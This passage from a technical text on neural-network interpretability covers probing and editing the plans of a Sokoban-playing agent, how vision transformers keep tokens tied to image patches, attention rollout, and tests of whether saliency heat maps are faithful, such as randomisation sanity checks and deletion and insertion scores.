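A probe could detect a plan that the network doesn't use. Bush and colleagues tested for this with puzzles in which the agent could take a short or a long route, or could push a box along one. The agent normally chose the short route. For each answer, the probe has a list of 32 weights, and adding these to a cell's activations makes the probe more likely to give that answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" to cells along the short route and those for the appropriate direction to cells at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

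| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights were about as large as those from the trained probes. They sometimes changed the route even though they did not represent a plan, which is why an edit needs a control. A large disturbance along the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the agent. The random weights' success rates varied greatly between sets of weights, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent's route. The probe weights were much more reliable, especially in the third layer.

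Taufeeque and colleagues point out that these were simple, specially designed puzzles. They tested the idea on thousands of positions from difficult levels, using an edit that adapts to the existing activations. If $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ the probe's weights for the desired answer, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\|p\|^2}\, p$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that answer to at least $\alpha$. For example, if $p = (3, 4)$, the current score is 5, and $\alpha$ is 30, the edit adds 3 to the first activation and 4 to the second. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions and for "never" to zero.

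| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts an edit as successful if it works for at least one of the other three directions without immediately trapping the box. The columns differ greatly for box directions because the edits mostly failed when the new move would have made the puzzle unsolvable. The consequences of the push apparently still affected the network's decision.

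The probe predicted the agent's direction well, but edits based on it rarely changed that direction. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that reading information from a network is different from finding what drives its behaviour. The network may still use the agent's planned route, because the edits may have missed the relevant channels.

Larger edits aren't a simple solution. When $\alpha$ was too high, the agent began to act at random, and when it was too low, nothing happened. If the researchers forced the agent into a worse plan and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. They suspect that part of the problem was editing only the current square. The other squares still held the old plan, so the network had contradictory information.

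They also used the grid to run the agent on larger boards. A convolutional layer can process a grid of any size, but the fully connected layers at the end of the DRC work only on 10×10 boards. The researchers replaced those layers with probes that read the next action in every cell, and combined the results over the grid. They didn't retrain the convolutional layers. The modified network solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, but solving any of them required its plans to work beyond the board size used in training.

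### Channels that store the plan directly

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes by inspecting all 96 channels of the DRC by hand. They classified 59 as path channels, in which a high value in a cell means that the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from that square. Looking for something visible beneath a bright cell, as people do with heat maps, would fail here because the square may be empty floor that a box will cross 20 moves later.

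To test the classification, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves but let the network recompute their values from the current board. This reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

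Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with at most 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. They conclude that the probes had given some of their weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence for this is good for the agent's movements, but for boxes the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the two studies may not have used levels of the same difficulty. Editing another group of channels changed the action 99.7% of the time, but these channels hold the next action just before the final layers, so editing them is close to choosing the action by hand.

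Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with separate channels for moves in the near and more distant future. The long-term channel for the second box can be active before the first box has crossed, and the short-term channel takes over afterward.

The plan grows through the filters that connect the path channels. Many of these filters copy values to a neighbouring cell, so repeated use extends a path one square at a time. Some extend paths forwards from boxes, and others backwards from targets. Obstacles such as walls produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along a dead-end path until the path disappears. When two directions are active in the same cell, connections between their channels let the stronger one suppress the weaker. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, the researchers set the connections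 between the "down" and "right" box channels to zero, and both routes stayed active instead of only one.

They found the same kinds of filters in four other networks trained from different random starting weights. They could not name a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, but they understood the filters well enough to improve the network on a 40×40 level, a task outside its training. Long paths were unstable on that level, and multiplying the path-extending filters by 1.4 stabilised the paths enough for the agent to solve the level.

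## Heat maps for vision transformers

In the Sokoban networks, the plan for each square stayed mainly in that square's cell, and each convolution passed information only between neighbouring cells. In a vision transformer, however, any part of the image can affect any other from the first layer, so a heat map drawn from a late layer depends on the network having learned during training to keep information in spatial order.

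### How an image becomes tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. To make each token, the network multiplies the patch's pixels by learned weights, which are the same for every patch, and adds a position embedding, a list of numbers that differs for each position. In the common ViT-B/16 design, the patches are 16 pixels wide, so a 224×224-pixel image gives 14×14 = 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. Many designs also add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and their final layer computes the class scores from this token alone.

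Each layer, or block, starts with self-attention. Every token computes a query, a key and a value from its own numbers. Token $i$ compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token and takes a weighted average of the values $v_j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each token $i$. The block computes attention several times in parallel, in "heads" with separate learned weights. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. Skip connections, the same as the shortcuts in a ResNet, add each step's input to its output.

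*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) contrasts this design with convolution, whose built-in locality restricts how information moves across an image. The attention formula contains no positions, so without position embeddings, shuffling the patches would shuffle the tokens in the same way and leave the class scores unchanged. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, tested different embeddings with a classifier trained on five images per class. Accuracy was 61.4% without embeddings, 64.2% with the patches numbered in a single sequence, and 64.0% with rows and columns encoded. Encoding rows and columns brought no benefit over numbering the patches, so the network apparently learns the two-dimensional layout from the images.

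### What ties a late token to its patch

Skip connections carry a token's earlier contents forward in the same position. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the size of what these connections carry with that of what each step adds. The ratio was much higher in vision transformers than in ResNet-50. In the first half of the network, the class token changed little while the patch tokens changed a lot, and the reverse was true in the second half. From about halfway through, the patch tokens' effective receptive fields covered most of the image but still peaked at the token's own patch. This peak was much weaker before the skip connection added the earlier contents back.

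Training data also affects whether the first layers attend locally. After training on JFT-300M, a very large collection of photographs, some heads in those layers attended mostly to nearby patches and others to the whole image. Large models trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in those layers, and they classified images less accurately.

Raghu and colleagues tested how well tokens in the final block match their positions by comparing each token with the image patches at every position. Their similarity measure was high when pairs of images with similar tokens also had similar patches. In vision transformers with a class token, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, while tokens at the border also resembled other border patches. Each cell of a ResNet's feature map was similar to patches across a much broader area.

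The match was much weaker for a vision transformer trained with global average pooling instead of a class token. Averaging uses every patch token to compute the class score, so each token tends to take on information about the whole image. Classifiers trained on single patch tokens from the highest layers did well in the averaging network and poorly in the class-token network, which supports this explanation. Both designs are in use. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists CeiT and T2T-ViT as using a class token, and Swin Transformer and CPVT as using averaging.

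Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agree that tokens stay local through most of the network. In one photograph, a channel in the fifth layer was active over the gravel but not over the lizard sitting on it. But they found that the last block mixes the tokens. A ViT-B/16 classified 84.2% of ImageNet images correctly using its class token. When they applied its final classifier to single patch tokens instead, accuracy was still 75.8% on average, so most patch tokens held information about the whole image by then.

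The two studies used differently trained networks, which may explain the disagreement. In a class-token network, the patch tokens leaving the last block have no effect on the class score, so training doesn't directly determine what they contain. The patch tokens entering that block are a safer basis for a heat map, because both studies suggest that they still match their patches.

### Background tokens that hold global information

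Some tokens stop corresponding to their image patches much earlier. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had L2 norms (overall sizes) roughly ten times larger than the rest. These tokens appeared mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. In the largest version of DINOv2, they emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of the training. The three smallest versions had none.

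Darcet and colleagues then trained linear models to read different facts from a single token:

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The high-norm tokens held less information about their own patches and far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. Such a token can produce a bright spot in a heat map, even over empty sky.

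To fix this, they added register tokens, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and that the network discards at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they used four. Registers had little effect on classification but often helped a method that finds objects from the patch tokens. On one dataset, the method's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, a network trained on labels. With OpenCLIP, which learns from images and captions, the score fell from 38.8 to 37.1, so cleaner maps did not always make objects easier to locate.

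Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten units in the fully connected part of one layer. When they copied these units' highest activations to other positions and set the units' other activations to zero, the high-norm tokens moved there, and so did the class token's attention. They could arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart, or move them into an extra token outside the image without retraining the network. With the extra token, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. But setting the units to zero everywhere lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. The network needs the stored information, but where it is stored is a poor guide to which part of the image matters.

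Registers make attention maps cleaner partly by moving some of the attention to tokens the maps don't show. A map of the patches doesn't show what information the class token gets from the registers, or which patches that information came from.

In research from 2026, registers do more than store information. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that features from registers align more with high-level concepts, while features from high-norm patch tokens more often reflect structure or texture. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) keeps the registers and uses them to pass information between images in a sequence. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the problem across architectures and counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each network as outliers. That cutoff labels some tokens as outliers even in a network with no separate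 high-norm group. Only the tests of what those tokens contain can therefore show whether a network has the problem.

### Grad-CAM on tokens

To apply Grad-CAM, a program can leave out the class token, rearrange the patch tokens into a grid and treat each of the 768 numbers in a token as a channel. If the network averages its final patch tokens and applies one linear layer, the map before the ReLU divides the class score exactly among the tokens, as class activation mapping does among cells. But Raghu and colleagues found that tokens match their patches less well in these networks.

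In a class-token network, the gradient of the class score is zero for every patch token that leaves the last block, so a map made there is blank. The map has to be made at an earlier point, such as the tokens entering that block. A token's gradient there depends on how much attention the class token gives it. Grad-CAM loses these differences by averaging the gradients across tokens, as it does across cells in a convolutional network. HiResCAM keeps the differences, but its guarantee doesn't apply because the attention weights depend on the tokens.

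The token grid is still coarse, and *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) notes that bilinear upsampling blurs it. A larger image produces more tokens, but doubling the image's width and height multiplies the number of token pairs by 16. JAFAR instead enlarges the network's features using the original image as a guide, so their boundaries follow visible edges. A heat map made from these features could look sharp without showing that the network used those edges.

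### Why attention weights are not an attribution

Transformers already compute attention weights, so many people display the last layer's weights from the class token to the patches as a heat map. But an attention weight shows how much of a patch's value the class token takes in, not how that value affects the score. Suppose the class token gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their full values would add 0 and 10 to the "dog" score. The first patch then contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, although the map is nine times brighter over the first. The weights are also the same whichever class the map is meant to explain. By the last layer, a patch's token may also hold information from other patches.

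Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, deals with the mixing between patches. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, describe how it works. In each layer $l$, it averages the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$. It then adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

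$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R^{(l)} = \hat A^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

The class token's row of the final matrix gives the heat map. Suppose that in the first of two layers, patch 2 attends only to patch 1, and the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to patch 2. The last layer's attention assigns all the weight to patch 2, whereas rollout assigns 0.25 to each patch and 0.5 to the class token. The two patches get equal weight because half of what patch 2 holds after the first layer came from patch 1.

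Rollout still doesn't account for the values, the fully connected steps or the class. It also weights attention and skip connections equally, but only by convention. Raghu and colleagues found that the balance varies between layers and that skip connections usually contribute more, so rollout may exaggerate how far information spreads.

Relevance propagation starts from a class score and passes it backwards through the network. Attention complicates this because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both are computed from the tokens. A rule that divides relevance in proportion to fixed weights doesn't determine how much relevance each factor should get. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined relevance propagation with the gradients of the attention weights, which makes the map specific to a class. Other researchers change the network, for instance by using several class tokens. Eshghi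 and colleagues list separating classes and aligning tokens with pixels among the remaining difficulties for such methods.

### The audit of inspection models

Jia and colleagues tested whether a heat-map method works better when it suits the way a network computes its class scores. They used WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps that mark each chip as working or defective. About 173,000 of the maps are labeled as showing one of eight defect patterns or no pattern. They resized the maps to 64×64 pixels and trained four kinds of network, three times each.

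The study used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, which has a class token, and Grad-CAM for the other models. Swin-Tiny is also a transformer, but it limits attention to small windows, merges patches in stages and averages its final grid. The study scored the maps by deletion, which blanks the highest-ranked pixels first (a lower score is better), and insertion, which restores them first (a higher score is better).

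| Network and method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 |

According to the paper's abstract, rollout's lead in deletion exceeds 1.1 standard deviations against all three alternatives, but the detailed results give about 0.95 for Swin. The lead remained on 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly, so ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy doesn't explain it.

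Jia and colleagues also ran several controls on one trained network of each kind. They ranked the pixels at random, replaced the usual method with RISE, and blurred the highest-ranked pixels instead of blanking them.

| Deletion score | Usual method | Random order | RISE | Usual method, blurred pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
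| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Grad-CAM's ranking was hardly better than a random order, and for DenseNet121 it was worse. RISE did well on all four networks, so each did depend on particular regions, and Grad-CAM had failed to rank them. But this test favours RISE, which also works by blanking pixels. With blurring instead of blanking, rollout lost its lead and ResNet18 scored best. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact defect may leave enough of it for the network to recognise.

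The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of map type from that of resolution. ViT-Tiny used patches 4 pixels wide, so rollout had 256 cells to rank, while Swin's last grid had four. In their standard form, the two convolutional networks shrink each side of an image 32-fold, which would also leave four cells. A map made from four numbers can do little more than pick out a quarter of the wafer. This fits the researchers' description of the convolutional networks' maps as blobs in one quadrant that hardly changed with the defect.

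Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny to separate the effect of the method from that of the resolution. It scored 0.492, about the same as a random order, which they took as evidence that rollout's advantage comes from reading the attention weights and not from the finer patches. But they made the map from the last transformer layer, and if they used that layer's output, the gradients for the patches were zero whatever the network had learned. The Grad-CAM map they show for ViT-Tiny is blank, as it would be with zero gradients, so the control may not be a valid test of Grad-CAM on tokens. The class token's attention in the last layer alone scored 0.367, which is better evidence that following attention through all the layers helped.

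The ranking reversed on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned each ImageNet-pretrained network once to detect defects, then tested the maps on 200 images of defective objects.

| Network and method | Deletion | Deletion with RISE | Overlap with marked defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
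| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Rollout overlapped the defects best but had the worst deletion score, so better localisation again did not mean greater faithfulness. The 256-pixel-wide images would give Grad-CAM an 8×8 grid in the standard designs, and this finer grid may have helped it. The pretraining, the task and the type of image also changed, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

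Jia and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for networks that keep a spatial grid, including Swin, and rollout for networks with a class token. They also advise checking the maps against RISE and reporting how the test replaces pixels. The recommendation for Swin rests mainly on MVTec AD, because on the wafers its Grad-CAM maps scored only 0.035 better than a random order.

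## Tests of whether a heat map is faithful

Jia and colleagues tested heat maps on semiconductor wafers and found that attention rollout scored best when they blanked the highlighted pixels, but not when they blurred them. Such disagreements are hard to settle because nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the network's weights, the pixels or the task and checking whether the map and the prediction respond as they would if the map were faithful.

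### Replacing the learned weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are overwritten. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using an Inception v3 classifier trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the map with the original after each step. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others as they were.

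In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
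| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline of the object stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed the weight test. The result for guided backpropagation agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that the method roughly redraws the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no network.

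For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included, but stayed well above zero when absolute values were used. This is because both methods multiply by the pixel's value. Suppose a digit has two white pixels with a value of 1 on a black background of 0. If the gradients at the white pixels are 2 and −3 before randomisation and −1 and 4 after it, the signs have reversed. But the background is 0 both times, so a map that shows only the size of each value still shows the digit.

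Grad-CAM's passing result also depends on the measure used. Adebayo and colleagues scored the maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM) as well, which compares two images patch by patch. They grouped Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps changed least by that measure.

Passing the weight-randomization test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and such a map can still be wrong. Grad-CAM passed, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues later found that it highlights regions that cannot affect the score.

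### The dispute over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the test because of the task. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a trained network and an untrained one may both respond mostly to it, and correct maps of the two would then look alike. ImageNet photographs raise a similar problem, since most show a single object near the centre.

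In their account, the task is a confounder because it influences both the trained network and the images used to test the map. They therefore average the effect of training over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained one. The original test is the special case in which every task is natural, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added an artificial task by deleting the bottom half of some digits and training a network to tell whether an image was complete. For a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map looked clearly different from an untrained network's, so the method does depend on the weights to some extent.

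Integrated gradients did better in another repetition of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. For each pair of matching patches $A$ and $B$ in two maps, SSIM multiplies two factors. The first compares the patches' average values, and the second compares their patterns:

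$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the second factor is close to zero. The test reads this as a large change and gives the noise an excellent score, although noise explains nothing. Pixel gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass. The formula also suggests why Grad-CAM did badly on this measure. In a patch that is nearly flat in both maps, the variances and covariance almost vanish and the second factor approaches 1. Grad-CAM's smooth maps contain many such patches.

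Their other objection is that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar. If the layers that are still trained don't respond to a patch of lake, no set of random weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the map should be blank there before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of channels is ten times as active as another of the same size, and it adds a positive amount to a unit with random weights. By their theorem, the chance that the weaker group adds more is only about 3%. Shortcuts preserve even more, because they let much of the signal bypass a randomised layer. When the researchers randomised one convolution in the last stage of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The map barely changed, as a faithful map should in that case.

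Binder and colleagues also found that the randomisation test disagrees with tests that alter the image. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the predictions of three networks fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which the randomisation test ranks higher.

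That gap doesn't show that guided backpropagation explains decisions. Blurring removes the fine edges that guided backpropagation highlights, and a map that doesn't depend on the class loses little on photographs with one main object. Five of the six researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores poorly on the randomisation test. But the argument about noise doesn't depend on this experiment. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, and recommend using the randomisation test only as pass or fail, without ranking the methods that pass.

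### Revised versions of the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise on the score. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network, so no trained layers remain to keep the map similar, and measures how much more complex the map becomes instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. Hedström et al. report that both versions are more reliable than the original. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes the same two changes.

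Kindermans and colleagues had suggested the opposite kind of test, which changes the input and the network in ways that cancel out, so the map should stay the same. For example, suppose the score is $2x$ for a pixel with a value of 3. If every pixel value rises by 1 and the network's bias falls by 2, the score is still 6, but gradient times input now gives the pixel 8 instead of 6. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats the two kinds of test as complementary.

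### Deleting and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion leave the weights alone and alter the image. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both measures along with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels in the order of the map, most important first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

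$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p_c\big(x^-_q\big)\,dq, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 p_c\big(x^+_q\big)\,dq$$

Here $x^-_q$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $q$ of pixels, $x^+_q$ is the blank or blurred image with only that fraction restored, and $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Suppose a decisive patch covers 10% of an image, and the probability is 1 if at least half of the patch is visible and 0 otherwise. If a map ranks the patch first, the probability drops to 0 after 5% of the image's pixels are deleted and rises to 1 after 5% are inserted, so the deletion area is 0.05 and the insertion area is 0.95. With a random order, each change happens after about half of the pixels, so both areas are about 0.5. Both scores use only the order of the pixels, so they can't detect whether a map exaggerates small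 differences in importance.

The areas depend heavily on the network and the pictures, so they mean little without a control. Two studies ran the same test with a random order as the control. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used photographs of 38 hand signs. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants, some of them diseased. Each study tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images, using a small convolutional network with about 0.3 million parameters.

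| Study and measure | Better of the two maps | Other map | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Hand signs, insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Plants, deletion (lower is better) | 0.340 | 0.356 | 0.225 |
| Plants, insertion (higher is better) | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

On the hand signs, both maps clearly beat the random order, and the better map's insertion score was 72% of the way from the random score to a perfect 1. On the plants, it was only 31% of the way, and both maps did worse than the random order on deletion.

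Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of evidence. A hand fills a much smaller part of its photograph, so when a map locates the hand, deleting the highlighted region can quickly remove most of the evidence. They conclude that insertion is the more informative measure for leaves. That may be right, but they reached this view after seeing unfavorable deletion results, and the insertion result is slightly better than chance.

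The random controls suggest another cause. If both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels, removing a random 30% of the pixels gives the same kind of image as restoring a random 70%, so the areas under the deletion and insertion curves should be nearly equal for a random order. In these studies they were 0.211 and 0.605 for hand signs, and 0.225 and 0.902 for plants. The deletion tests therefore probably used a harsher replacement than the insertion tests, such as black pixels instead of blurred ones.

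If so, a random order scattered black dots over the whole leaf, while Grad-CAM's order removed a single region. The plant network performs poorly on speckled images, and its accuracy fell from 99.57% to 20.16% under the strongest random noise that Mandal and colleagues tried. It tolerated moderate blur, which would help explain why even a random order scored 0.902 on insertion. A fairer control would use random maps as smooth as Grad-CAM's, so that both orders damage the image similarly.

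Both studies also masked each image with its map and recorded the average loss of confidence. For hand signs, the loss was 53.71% with Grad-CAM and 97.40% with Grad-CAM++. Ahmed and Syfullah take this as evidence that the sharper Grad-CAM++ maps leave out context the network uses. But a compact map also darkens more of the image, which may account for part of the difference.

### Retraining and better replacements

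An image with blacked-out patches or scattered dots is unlike anything in the training data. If the prediction collapses, the network may have lost the evidence it used, or the image may have become too unfamiliar. The result therefore also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, as it did in the wafer study.

ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a uniform colour, then trains a new network from scratch. Because the new network is trained on images altered this way, a fall in accuracy should mean that the replaced pixels held useful information. Several standard methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random choice of pixels.

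The retrained network is different from the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their heads, and a faithful map ranks the heads first. Once the heads are removed, the new network can learn to recognise dogs by their tails. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the map scores poorly even though it was right about the original network. ROAR also requires a lot of computation, since a new network must be trained for every method at every fraction of pixels removed.

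The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a method always highlights the whole bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which a network can still recognise a bird. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD (Remove and Debias) in 2022 to prevent this. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the outline of the removed region is harder to detect. ROAD tests the original network without retraining, which takes far less computation. The replacement works best for scattered pixels. In a large hole, most removed pixels have only other removed pixels as neighbours, so the replacement produces a smooth patch that may still be unlike the images the network was trained on.

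### Overlap with marked objects

A heat map can also be tested without altering images, by comparing it with regions that people have marked. The simplest version is the pointing game, which Jianming Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016. A map scores a hit if its highest value falls on the marked object, and the result is the share of hits. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, criticise the game for ignoring the rest of the map, which could highlight the whole background without affecting the score. They instead use intersection over union, the same overlap score that Bau and colleagues used for single channels. The pointing game is also easy when objects are large. If the object fills 40% of the picture, a random point hits it 40% of the time.

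A faithful map scores badly on both tests when it reveals that the network relies on a shortcut instead of the object. For example, the BagNets of Brendel and Bethge often identified a tench by the fingers of the person holding it. A faithful map for such a photograph highlights the fingers, so it misses in the pointing game and hardly overlaps the fish. A map that wrongly highlighted the fish would do well on both tests.

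A low score can mean either that the map is wrong or that the network uses the wrong evidence, so Hundal and colleagues measure overlap and faithfulness separately.

### Images with a known answer

Researchers can remove this ambiguity by building a task that the network can solve only by using a particular region. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and both were right 99% of the time. Because the two networks received the same pictures but had different tasks, their maps should highlight different parts of the pictures. In the examples shown, maps from the gradient and from guided backpropagation did highlight different parts.

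They also put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the espresso's group of five classes, never from the baboon's group. After further training on these pairs, a ResNet-18 classified about 77% of them correctly. Its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while maps from an untrained ResNet-18 and from one trained only on ImageNet highlighted both.

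Guided backpropagation therefore passed a test with a known answer, although Nie and colleagues had found that its maps barely differ between classes. The two findings are compatible because guided backpropagation can show which patterns a network still responds to, and this network had no reason to keep responding to baboons when "baboon" was never a label. A stricter test would be to train one network to recognise both objects and make a map for each. A method that ignores the class would highlight both objects in both maps.

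Tests with known answers also have limits. When the correct answer is "nothing added", the evidence is the absence of a shape, so no region is clearly the right one to highlight. A network that is right 77% of the time may be using the wrong photograph in some of the cases it gets wrong. A method's success on artificial images also doesn't guarantee faithful maps on other images, partly because maps can be altered while a network's predictions barely change.

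### Ninety checkpoints and several kinds of score

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests together to see whether some networks are easier to explain than others. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design that borrows from transformers, on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. From each of the nine training runs they kept ten checkpoints, or saved states of the network, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They counted these as 90 networks, though the ten from each run are not independent because they are the same network at different stages of training. For each one, they tested Grad-CAM maps and the concepts found by CRAFT.

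| What they measured | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
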